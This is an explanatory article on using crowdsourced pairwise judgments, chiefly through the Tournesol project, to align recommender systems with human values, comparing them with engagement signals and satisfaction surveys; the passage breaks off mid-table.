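# Using crowdsourced pairwise judgments to align recommender systems with human values

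## What it means to align a recommender with pairwise judgments

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items, or pieces of content, that a person sees, such as videos on YouTube's home page, posts in a social media feed or songs in a playlist. The companies that run large recommenders train them mostly on engagement signals, which are records of behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and minutes watched. A smaller group of researchers collects a different kind of training data. They show a person two items, ask which one a recommender ought to promote more, and use many such answers to reorder what other people see.

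Aligning a recommender means making its choices reflect what people value, which may differ from what they click on. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) treat whether recommenders align with human values as the overarching question about the technology. Comparisons between items are one proposed way to tell the system what people value.

### How a recommender orders items

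Platforms hold too many items to score all of them each time someone opens the app, so a recommender first gathers candidates, a smaller set of items that might suit that person. It then predicts how the person would respond to each candidate. Finally, it ranks the candidates by an objective, the quantity its designers built it to maximize.

X, formerly Twitter, has published the code of its For You feed, which makes it a convenient example. According to *x algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, the candidates come from two places: posts by accounts the user follows, and posts that a retrieval system finds across the rest of the network. A neural network then estimates the probability that this user will engage with each post in various ways, and the final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. With only two kinds of response it would look like this:

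score = (weight on likes × probability of a like) + (weight on replies × probability of a reply)

Changing the weights can change the ranking even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply. If a reply counts five times as much as a like, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.35, so B ranks first. If a reply counts the same as a like, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.11, so A ranks first.

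Somebody has to pick the weights, and accurate predictions don't determine which weights are right. The choice of objective is therefore an alignment problem as well as an engineering one. A better model of what people reply to makes the system better at getting replies, whether or not those replies are worth having. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (Stray, 2020) describes the standard worry that a social media product optimized for engagement may addict its users to clickbait.

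*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) takes the phrase "value alignment problem" from research on AI safety, where it means the problem of getting an AI system to behave in line with the values of whoever it acts for. The paper lists several parties whose goals matter for a recommender: the users, the system's designers, and society as a whole. These goals can conflict. Someone may enjoy a video that the rest of society would prefer not to see spread, and the company that runs the recommender may earn money either way. The two difficulties in setting the objective are therefore finding out what people value and deciding what to do when they disagree.

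### Repairing one problem at a time

Platforms already put human values into their objectives. Clickbait is the oldest case that Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell describe. Early recommenders showed people whatever they were most likely to click on, which rewarded catchy titles over good content. Yahoo and Facebook responded by also measuring "dwell time", the time a person spends on a page before returning to the list, and Facebook compared how often people shared a post with how often they clicked on it. These hand-made measures had limits. Facebook and Flipboard, a news app, later had people label examples of clickbait and used the labels to train classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories. The platforms could then detect clickbait in bulk and show less of it.

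Stray and colleagues call this practice values engineering. The designers identify and name a problem, build a dataset for it, usually with labels from paid workers or reports from users, and train a classifier on that data. They can then add the classifier's output to the recommender's training objective, launch only those system changes that reduce the measured amount of clickbait, or rank individual items lower when serving them.

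Values engineering has a decent record, but the evidence is limited. In the clickbait case, Stray and colleagues judge that learned classifiers worked better than hand-made metrics. They also discuss Facebook's decision in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions" as a stand-in for users' well-being, but the company had published no outcome data as of 2020.

Their main complaint is that the practice is reactive. A team usually starts work after a problem has become widespread, then needs months, sometimes years, to research it, collect labels and train a classifier. Fixing one problem can also create another that is harder to measure. For example, a platform that moves from maximizing clicks to maximizing time in the app may get less clickbait but more addiction. Designers also tend to fix the problems they and their friends can see, which favors their own moral views over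 everyone else's.

### From one comparison to a changed ranking

Pairwise judgments are also human-made data, but people produce them by answering a different kind of question. A hypothetical judge, Nadia, has just watched two videos about vaccines, a brisk one with an alarming title and a slow explanation by an epidemiologist. She opens Tournesol, a website for comparing YouTube videos, and places the two side by side.

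The site asks Nadia which of the two videos a recommender should promote widely. This standard of comparison is the criterion. The answer for the same pair can differ on other criteria, such as reliability or clarity. Nadia answers by moving a slider. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes the site's original design, in which 0 means the left-hand video is far better, 50 means the two are about equal, and 100 means the right-hand video is far better. The epidemiologist's video is on the right, and Nadia stops at 80. Her answer is a pairwise judgment, which is a statement about which of two items is better by a given criterion. In this case it also indicates how much better.

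Next, a statistical model assigns an individual score to each video Nadia has compared, so that the scores fit all her comparisons. If this was her first comparison of either video, the epidemiologist's video now has a higher individual score than the alarming one. The scores also rank videos she never compared directly. If she preferred the alarming video to a third one in another comparison, the model will tend to score the epidemiologist's video above that third video too.

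Other judges have compared some of the same videos as Nadia and reached different conclusions, so the platform combines everyone's individual scores for a video into one global score. It first has to adjust for differences in how judges use the numbers, and it gives some accounts less weight than others because some may be fake. A later paper from the project, also called *Tournesol* (2022), describes the whole sequence: the platform assigns each contributor a voting right, turns comparisons into scores, brings different people's scores onto a common scale, and merges them.

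In the last stage, the recommender ranks its candidates. It can sort them by global score alone or add that score as another term in a weighted sum like the one above. Either way, if enough judges agree with Nadia, the epidemiologist's video moves up the list even for a viewer who has never heard of Nadia or made a comparison.

Someone labelling clickbait has a narrower task, which is to say whether an item belongs in a category the company has already defined. Nadia gets a broad question about what deserves an audience, and she can weigh accuracy, importance and tone however she thinks right. She may be reacting to a fault that nobody at the company has named yet. If the method works, it should pick up problems without a team having to discover each one first.

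Pairwise judgments still require somebody to write the criteria. On Tournesol, the founding team did this, offering one default question and nine optional ones. The team's views also get a head start. Another limitation is that a comparison doesn't show whether either item is good enough to recommend. If Nadia compares two dreadful videos, she has to favour one or call it a tie, and the platform can't tell from her answer that it should stop recommending both. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists absolute scoring, which is useful for decisions that need a threshold, among the strengths of rating items one by one. A platform that wants to take down harassment will therefore probably still want a classifier.

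### Where the method comes from

Psychologists were asking people to compare things in pairs long before recommender systems existed. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn such comparisons into a scale. He applied the method to moral opinion as well as physical sensation, by asking students which of two crimes was more serious. Most people cannot put a number on the seriousness of a crime, but they can say which of two is worse. Thurstone used the amount of disagreement among their answers to estimate how far apart two crimes were on the scale, so a pair where 95 people in 100 chose the same crime as worse would be farther apart than a pair where only 55 did.

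In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model based on much the same idea, in which the chance that a person prefers one item to another depends on the difference between the items' scores. The Bradley-Terry model and its extensions are still the usual way to turn comparisons into scores, and Tournesol uses a version of it.

Using measured moral opinions to make decisions is much more recent. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), used answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors which of two groups a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They fitted a model of each voter's preferences, then combined the models' predicted votes to decide dilemmas the voters had never seen. The result therefore depends on how well each model predicts its voter's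 choices.

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented in 2019, applied the approach at a non-profit whose volunteer drivers deliver surplus food. The non-profit needed a rule for choosing which recipient should get each donation. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, partly by comparing possible recipients in pairs. For each new donation, the system combined the models' rankings using the Borda rule, under which a recipient gets more points the higher each model ranks it, and the recipient with the most points wins. According to Stray and colleagues, Lee's team reported that the new algorithm distributed food better and that people perceived it as fairer. These results are encouraging, although they were reported by the people who designed the system. The setting also suited the method because the community was small, its members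 shared a purpose and they had little reason to cheat, none of which is true of a public video platform.

Human comparisons are best known today for their use in training language models. As with recommenders, developers ask people which of two texts is better and fit a model to the answers. The people judging for a language model usually compare two answers that models have just generated for the same prompt, as visitors do on the French government platform that *compar:IA* (2026) describes, and the training changes what the model will write. A recommender's judges instead compare finished items, often on unrelated subjects, and their answers only change which of those items people see.

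### Tournesol

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is the main attempt to do all this in public for a recommender. Its president and co-founder, Lê-Nguyên Hoang, worked on AI security at MIT and at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, and runs a YouTube science channel with more than 220,000 subscribers, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. Hoang told VentureBeat, in *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, that the project grew out of five years of discussion with EPFL colleagues about the safety of large-scale algorithms, and that his own experience on YouTube had made him worry about recommendations and troll campaigns. He and a few friends spent a year building the platform in their spare time, and in April 2021 they set up a non-profit association to run it.

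Hoang and colleagues have the ambitious aim of assembling a large, secure and trustworthy database of human judgments about what algorithms should recommend widely and what they should stop recommending. They start from the premise that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, because a malicious party could poison the data to steer the algorithm, and they conclude that safe algorithms must begin with a dataset like theirs. The premise seems largely right, but it only counts against the data that platforms use now. Showing that comparisons from volunteers are more trustworthy would take separate evidence. Fifteen of the paper's 16 authors gave the Tournesol association as an affiliation.

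Anyone can download Tournesol's public comparisons from its site and reuse them under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution and the same terms for adaptations. Judges, whom Tournesol calls contributors, can mark a video as private if they fear social or political trouble over their opinion of it. The public file leaves out every comparison that involves a video marked private, but those comparisons still count towards the global scores. Outsiders can therefore use the file to study how people judge videos, but they can't fully recompute the scores shown on the site.

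Most viewers would encounter Tournesol through its browser extension, which shows the project's recommendations on the YouTube home page, even to people without a Tournesol account. Account holders can also use it to compare videos they have just watched or save videos to compare later. The extension does not change YouTube's own recommender, so for now Tournesol supplements YouTube's objective without replacing it.

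By the project's own count, the dataset had over 137,000 comparisons of over 27,000 videos by over 7,000 contributors in August 2023. That is an average of roughly 20 comparisons per contributor and, since each comparison involves two videos, about ten per video. The averages may hide an uneven distribution, since a few enthusiasts often do much of the work on volunteer projects. The count is also three years old, so it indicates the dataset's rough scale rather than its current size.

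More recent evidence shows that the project is still active and fairly small. In May 2026 Tournesol released version 3.11.2 of its Firefox extension, which then had 1,707 users. On the extension's page in the Firefox store, the project was still asking for "a very large panel of citizens" to take part. There is also a Chrome edition, so the total number of users is higher. The research has continued too. Fageot and colleagues' paper of February 2026 has five authors, three of whom, including Hoang, list the association as an affiliation.

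## What engagement data measure and what they miss

Tournesol relies on a few thousand volunteers, whereas a platform collects engagement signals at almost no cost whenever someone opens a feed. It needs no recruited or paid judges and no survey questions. Engagement signals also reflect individual tastes, which a score pooled from many judges can't do by itself. A recommender can learn from them that one viewer likes chess and another likes restored tractors without either filling in a form.

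Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, from stated preferences, which they report when asked. They have usually trusted revealed preferences more. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reasons, which are that stated preferences may not predict behaviour and that the survey situation can influence the answers. For example, someone who never watches documentaries may tell a researcher that they love them, but few people would watch a forty-minute video just to be polite.

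Ranking by engagement also keeps people coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of 18 people from large platforms and research institutions, and presents its conclusions alongside published and leaked experiments. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These effects are large, but they can't be attributed entirely to predicted engagement, because the platforms' normal feeds contain many other ranking terms.

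According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention, or whether users keep returning, and would sacrifice a lot of engagement to get it. A defender of engagement data could reasonably argue that people leave services they dislike, so a platform that learns which behaviour predicts return visits should end up serving people well. If one signal is misleading, the platform can pick a better one, as YouTube did in 2012 when it stopped maximizing clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks dropped at first, but retention rose in the long run.

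### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The argument is weaker if people spend time on things they would rather have less of. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, thinking that the guest loves chips, even though the guest may be hoping that someone will move it.

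One mathematical model assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy, so its results do not depend on greed. A user sees one item after another, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control over whether the user continues. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without making a decision. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay on the platform.

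The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items have no value to it. Every item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time.

A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user remains until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these is a loss of W. Adding the phases gives:

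expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can see this coming. If the expected net gain is negative, the user stays away altogether.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, so each item has a net value of one unit while interest lasts. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The table shows what happens when the platform changes p or q.

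| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net gain to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The session grows from five items to nine whether the content is very moreish or stays interesting for longer. The user gains 1 in the first case and 9 in the second, but a platform that records only session length can't tell which has happened.

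The retention argument is weak here too. As the platform raises p from the starting point, the user stays and sessions get longer, until at p = 5/6 the user sees ten items and gains nothing. If p rises slightly further, the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero gain.

However, moreish content isn't always bad. If raising p to 0.5 also raised the average value of an item from 2 to 2.5, the net gain would rise from 5 to 6.5. Whether engagement is a good guide can therefore depend on the range of content.

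The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is contested. Someone who watches rubbish after a hard day may stand by that choice. Real platforms also have much richer data than session length, and the paper suggests that even a little more data could help them work out what kind of content they are serving. But the basic difficulty remains whoever runs the recommender. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plugin that re-ranked a feed for the user's benefit, using only data on the user's activity, would also have to favour engaging content. Tournesol's extension can avoid this only because it uses a different kind of data.

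### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues looked for the gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-work site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They needed this chronological feed as a baseline because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

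Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They said what emotions each author expressed, what emotions they felt themselves and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like that one. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet made them feel about their own side and the other side.

The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), based on how much the answers about the chronological tweets varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.8 SD a large one. Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility to the reader's political opponents or other out-groups (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The engagement feed also left readers feeling worse about the other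 side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

Users rated the tweets in Twitter's engagement feed as slightly more wanted overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological feed's. So the algorithm wasn't systematically showing people tweets they didn't want, but it did worse than no algorithm on politics, where a bad recommendation probably does more harm to other people.

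The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had judged, giving it 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more like it. They then kept the top ten. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

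The stated-preference feed was less partisan than the engagement feed almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Asking people what they want to see may give them a feed that is calmer but also agrees with them more.

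Milli and colleagues made a small change that seemed to help. They broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile one instead of choosing at random. The resulting feed had much less hostile content and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side. In effect, it combined users' stated preferences with a value that the designers chose.

The evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence for this remedy. The team preregistered its comparison of the engagement and chronological feeds, but its analysis of the stated-preference feed was exploratory. Nobody scrolled through that feed. It was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study recorded their feeds at a single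 moment.

### What algorithms learn from automatic behaviour

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) offers a general explanation for such gaps. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person, so a system that maximizes predictive accuracy will learn them best. It then shows people more of what triggers those reactions and trains on their responses. This position paper presents no new data, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea.

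In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned participants in a lab experiment to make choices either in a hurry or at their own pace. Participants tended to favour their own social group, especially when rushed. The researchers then used the choices to train a recommender that ranked movie reviews. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, rushed choices produced a more biased recommender than unrushed ones, and the bias was easier to detect in the recommender's output than in the participants' own answers.

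Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India: the News Feed, which ranks posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. People react to posts fairly automatically, but they choose whom to add as a friend more deliberately. The team found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users the posts of their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users the posts of their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in People You May Know. The lab result is cleaner evidence because participants were randomly assigned to hurry, while ranking posts differs from ranking people in many ways besides how deliberately users choose.

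These findings are in tension with the Twitter study, where reflection seemed to increase favouritism. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, unlike much racial or religious bias. If they are right, slowing people down removes only the biases they would regret.

Some kinds of engagement also reflect people's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They compared the values users said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values a language model detected in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm amplified. The second correlation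 was clearly negative for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans, though in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Likes and reposts matched people's values reasonably well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action. Replies didn't, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but the ranking weights that Twitter published in 2023 counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

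A platform could therefore get closer to people's values by using better engagement signals, as the defender of engagement data would say. But trying to retain users may work against this. Participants in a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said that high-effort engagement, such as a long comment, tends to matter more for retention than low-effort engagement, so the behaviour that best predicts a return visit may include a lot of arguing. Epstein and colleagues had usable engagement records from only 149 people, and they say that others still need to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

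### Young adults as feed designers

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared behaviour and judgment more directly. They gave young American adults one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but engaged with both about equally. The researchers defined quality mainly by ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses the reliability of news outlets.

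We can't tell from this how common the gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had one and excluded the four who didn't. After other exclusions and dropouts, 20 participants remained.

In the interviews, each participant picked an invented person, such as an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative, and built a news feed for them from 15 posts. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than random orderings did, and they had more trustworthy sources near the top. Most participants also found their own feeds more satisfying, but this is weak evidence because people tend to like what they have made.

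Kim and colleagues' participants mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement feed did, unlike the stated-preference feed on Twitter. The wording of the question may partly explain the difference. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves, whereas Kim and colleagues asked what should be in someone else's feed, which is closer to what Nadia does on Tournesol. Kim and colleagues had only 20 participants and used a deliberately balanced set of posts, so this is only weak evidence.

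Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two of them reasoned as a social media company would and tried to hold the user's attention. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but they didn't know which news outlets were reliable and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Having plenty of time to think didn't make up for this lack of knowledge, and a pairwise judgment by someone in their position would have the same weakness.

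### The questions platforms already ask

Large platforms optimize for more than engagement. Most give substantial weight to quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is viewing it. Clickbait classifiers produce one such score.

Using these scores can reduce engagement at first but increase it over months or years. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed some of them from the ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, the group was viewing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than they were. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so an ordinary test could have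 misled both companies about the long-term effect.

Platforms also survey people about particular items. YouTube has asked viewers what they thought of a video, and Facebook has asked whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop used predictions of how users would answer such surveys. Platforms usually survey a random sample of users, so the heaviest users don't dominate the results as they do likes and comments. Buttons such as "see less like this" also let people state a preference, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use them.

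Few users answer a survey about any given item, so the platform has to train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Answers also depend heavily on wording, such as whether the question asks if people like a post or if it is good for the world. On five-point scales, people tend to give nearly everything a 4 or a 5. A company can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a demotion it already wanted to make.

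In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using these surveys in ranking improves retention. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) provides some. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A small model learns to predict the answers, partly from the main recommender's predictions of engagement. The ranking formula includes this prediction as an additional term, which modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and lowers those with a low one.

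In the survey, users said that only 48.3% of the videos Facebook's earlier rules had identified as matching their interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure. The company was assessing its own product, and one would expect a model trained on the survey to improve survey ratings. The rise in engagement is more informative, because it suggests that a platform can ask people what interests them without losing their attention.

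In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), another group at Meta, surveyed users in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025 to find the best question to ask. They asked separate samples whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers about returning best predicted whether people came back the next day, and a ranking that used those answers improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day test.

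That result is useful to a platform, but the winning question measures the platform's goal more directly than the user's. A guest at the party who wishes the host would move the bowl could still truthfully say they were very likely to come back for more chips.

### Three kinds of data compared

Pairwise judgments are stated preferences too, so they share some of the weaknesses of surveys. They are also scarce. Bakhshi and colleagues gathered nearly 199,000 survey answers in about two months, far more than Tournesol's total in August 2023. Judges have to know two items well enough to compare them, whereas survey respondents answer questions about one video they have just seen.

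In return, a project can ask judges whether an item deserves to reach other people, which Facebook's interest survey doesn't ask. Judges also answer without being tempted by the next video. This should bring their answers closer to their volition, meaning what they would want to want on reflection, but comparing items doesn't guarantee careful thought. The lab participants who had to hurry were also making explicit choices, and a judge who races through twenty pairs may be no more reflective than they were.

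The table compares the three sources, which a recommender can combine, as they usually work in practice.

| | Engagement signals | Satisfaction surveys | Pairwise judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volume** | Very high; every visit adds more | Thousands of answers a day on a large platform, with a model guessing the rest | Low; Tournesol took more than two years to pass 137,000 |
| **Cost** | Almost nothing per signal | Some of users' patience, plus work on wording and on correcting for people who don't answer | High per answer; a volunteer's time or a paid judge's wages |
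| **Who is heard** | All users, but the most active count for most | A random sample of users, minus those who ignore the question | People who volunteer or whom the project hires |
| **Reflection invited** | Little, especially for quick reactions | Some; usually one brief question about an item just seen | More; the judge weighs two items by a stated criterion, but can still rush |
| **Ease of manipulation** | Fairly easy; coordinated groups can inflate likes and shares | Hard for outsiders, who can't choose when the survey appears; easier for the company, which picks the wording | Easy on an open site unless the project limits the influence of fake accounts |

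## Deciding what to ask the judges

Tournesol's scoring software receives each comparison as two videos and a number, and it fits scores to those numbers in the same way whatever question the judges were asked. Only the question's wording determines whether a high score means that a video is funny, accurate or good for the public, so whoever writes the question in effect chooses the recommender's objective.

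Suppose that Nadia is a nurse, and that she has just watched a three-minute comedy sketch about airport queues and a forty-minute lecture on using painkillers safely. She might answer four questions about the same pair like this:

| Question | Nadia's answer | Whose interest it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you like more? | The sketch | Her own, as she feels now |
| Which was more worth your time? | The sketch, because she learned everything in the lecture years ago | Her own, looking back |
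| Which is more reliable? | The lecture | That of anyone who might act on the information |
| Which should be recommended more widely? | The lecture, because most people don't know what it teaches | That of everyone the recommendation would reach, as she sees it |

All four answers are honest, but a platform that treated the first as an answer to the fourth question would wrongly conclude that a nurse thinks the public needs more jokes about airports.

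Disagreement also means something different for each question. If half the judges like the sketch more and half like the lecture more, nobody is wrong. If they split over which is more reliable, some of them are mistaken, and better-informed judges might settle the matter. A split over which to recommend widely could be of either kind, since judges may disagree about what the lecture gets right or about how much the public needs cheering up.

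Even a question about the user's own interest can be ambiguous. Meta asks viewers of its short videos whether a video matches their interests. Slow Boring's *The case against Meta* separates "I want to" from "I ought to", and argues that "interested" is the wrong word for what Meta optimizes, because people who had watched something interesting would feel satisfied afterwards instead of guilty. This is one commentator's reaction, but a viewer who understands the word that way could answer no about a video they had happily watched to the end.

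Asking judges about their personal taste also can't establish what a good overall mix would be. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* contrasts personalization with normative concerns about how algorithms curate culture. It points out that studies have found that recommenders amplify some genres and overlook others, but haven't offered guidance on what appropriate curation would look like. The question about wide recommendation asks the judges to supply that standard.

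A comparison can't show whether either item is good enough, so it is poorly suited to the question about time. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) concerns systems that suggest places to go, where people spend time and money getting there whether or not they enjoy themselves. It proposes that when it is uncertain whether a suggestion will benefit the user, the recommender should make a safer one or none at all. A recommender can't do this if it only has data showing that someone preferred the museum to the aquarium.

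### One default question and nine optional ones

Tournesol's default criterion is a societal one, "Should be largely recommended", where "largely" is probably a literal translation of the French *largement*, meaning widely. According to the project's 2021 paper, *Tournesol*, the team chose it because it is arguably the judgment that matters most for building a recommender. They made it the only default because they feared that complicated questions would overwhelm newcomers. Judges can also use any of nine optional criteria.

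| Optional criterion | What the written description asks for |
|---|---|
| Reliable and not misleading | Nearly all viewers come away with a better picture of the world, despite their biases |
| Important and actionable | Information with major consequences, and plans that would have a large impact |
| Engaging and thought-provoking | Catches a larger audience's attention and makes them curious or question their beliefs |
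| Encourages better habits | Succeeds in motivating viewers to improve themselves |
| Clear and pedagogical | Helps viewers understand everything that leads to the conclusion |
| Layman-friendly | A very large audience can follow it |
| Diversity and inclusion | Celebrates diversity and appeals to minority groups |
| Resilience to backfiring risks | Safe to recommend to all sorts of viewers, with little risk of misunderstanding |
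| Entertaining and relaxing | Entertains and relaxes viewers |

The team warned researchers not to expect most judges to read these descriptions thoroughly. Judges would more likely rely on their own understanding of each criterion, based mostly on its name. This can matter a lot, because an accurate lecture that half its audience would misunderstand is reliable in the ordinary sense but does not meet Tournesol's description, which concerns the effect on viewers.

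Six of the nine names also join two qualities with "and". A horror film can be entertaining without being relaxing, and a report on a distant famine can be important without giving the viewer anything to do. Each judge has to decide which quality counts, and the data don't show which one they chose.

Better explanations would probably help, but only up to a point. In *Whose Values?* (2025), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of 19 basic values, such as caring, humility and tradition. Participants first practised on invented posts with clear answers, then had to pass a short test. Each participant rated 30 of the 5,211 posts.

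They still read the same posts quite differently. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of a post was 0.201, where 1 means they ranked the 19 values in the same order and 0 means their orders were unrelated. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw strong concern for other people and no tradition, but some took it as a reminder to be humble about judging strangers, while others saw much less humility in it.

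The researchers rightly call their measure extremely conservative. If two people each see a single value in a post but choose different ones, the correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree about the other 17. The calculation also leaves out pairs who see no values in a post, even though they agree perfectly. The difference between one person's rating and the average of the other raters is easier to interpret. It was 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and 1.6 points for humility.

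For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value predicted whether they would see it in a post, so they may have been projecting their own values onto the posts. Tournesol's judges may agree more, because they compare videos instead of rating posts and because reliability is a more factual matter than humility. Judgments of "diversity and inclusion" and "encourages better habits" seem more prone to projection.

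### Combining the criteria

Asking judges about ten criteria is only worth their effort if the answers differ from one criterion to another. In its 2021 data, the Tournesol team found that most criteria correlated weakly with one another, which suggested that the list was reasonable. But some were partly redundant, since scores for reliability, clarity and resilience to backfiring tended to rise and fall together, as did scores for "important and actionable" and "encourages better habits".

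Two correlated criteria don't necessarily measure the same thing. Clear videos may be more reliable, or judges who can't check a claim may trust whoever explains it well. In the second case, the reliability score partly measures clarity, and dropping clarity as redundant would hide the problem. The dataset was also new, and a few contributors provided most of the ratings, so the correlation may reflect their habits.

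The correlations were lower among the top tenth of videos, as the team expected from a statistical effect called Berkson's paradox. A video can reach the top by being excellent in one respect and ordinary in another, so looking only at top videos weakens the correlation between the two qualities. The separate criteria are therefore most informative for the videos that users are most likely to see.

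Judging videos on separate criteria also leaves much of their overall ranking undecided. The Tournesol team counted more than 50 videos that no other video beat on all ten criteria. Ranking those videos requires deciding how much each criterion counts. Tournesol let users set a weight for each criterion, then ranked videos by the weighted sum of their scores.

A weighted sum can't express some reasonable views, whatever the weights. The Tournesol team gives the example of reliability. A reasonably reliable video seems vastly better than a misleading one, but an extremely reliable video doesn't seem vastly better than a reasonably reliable one. Consider three invented videos:

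| Video | Reliability | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading but hilarious | 0 | 10 |
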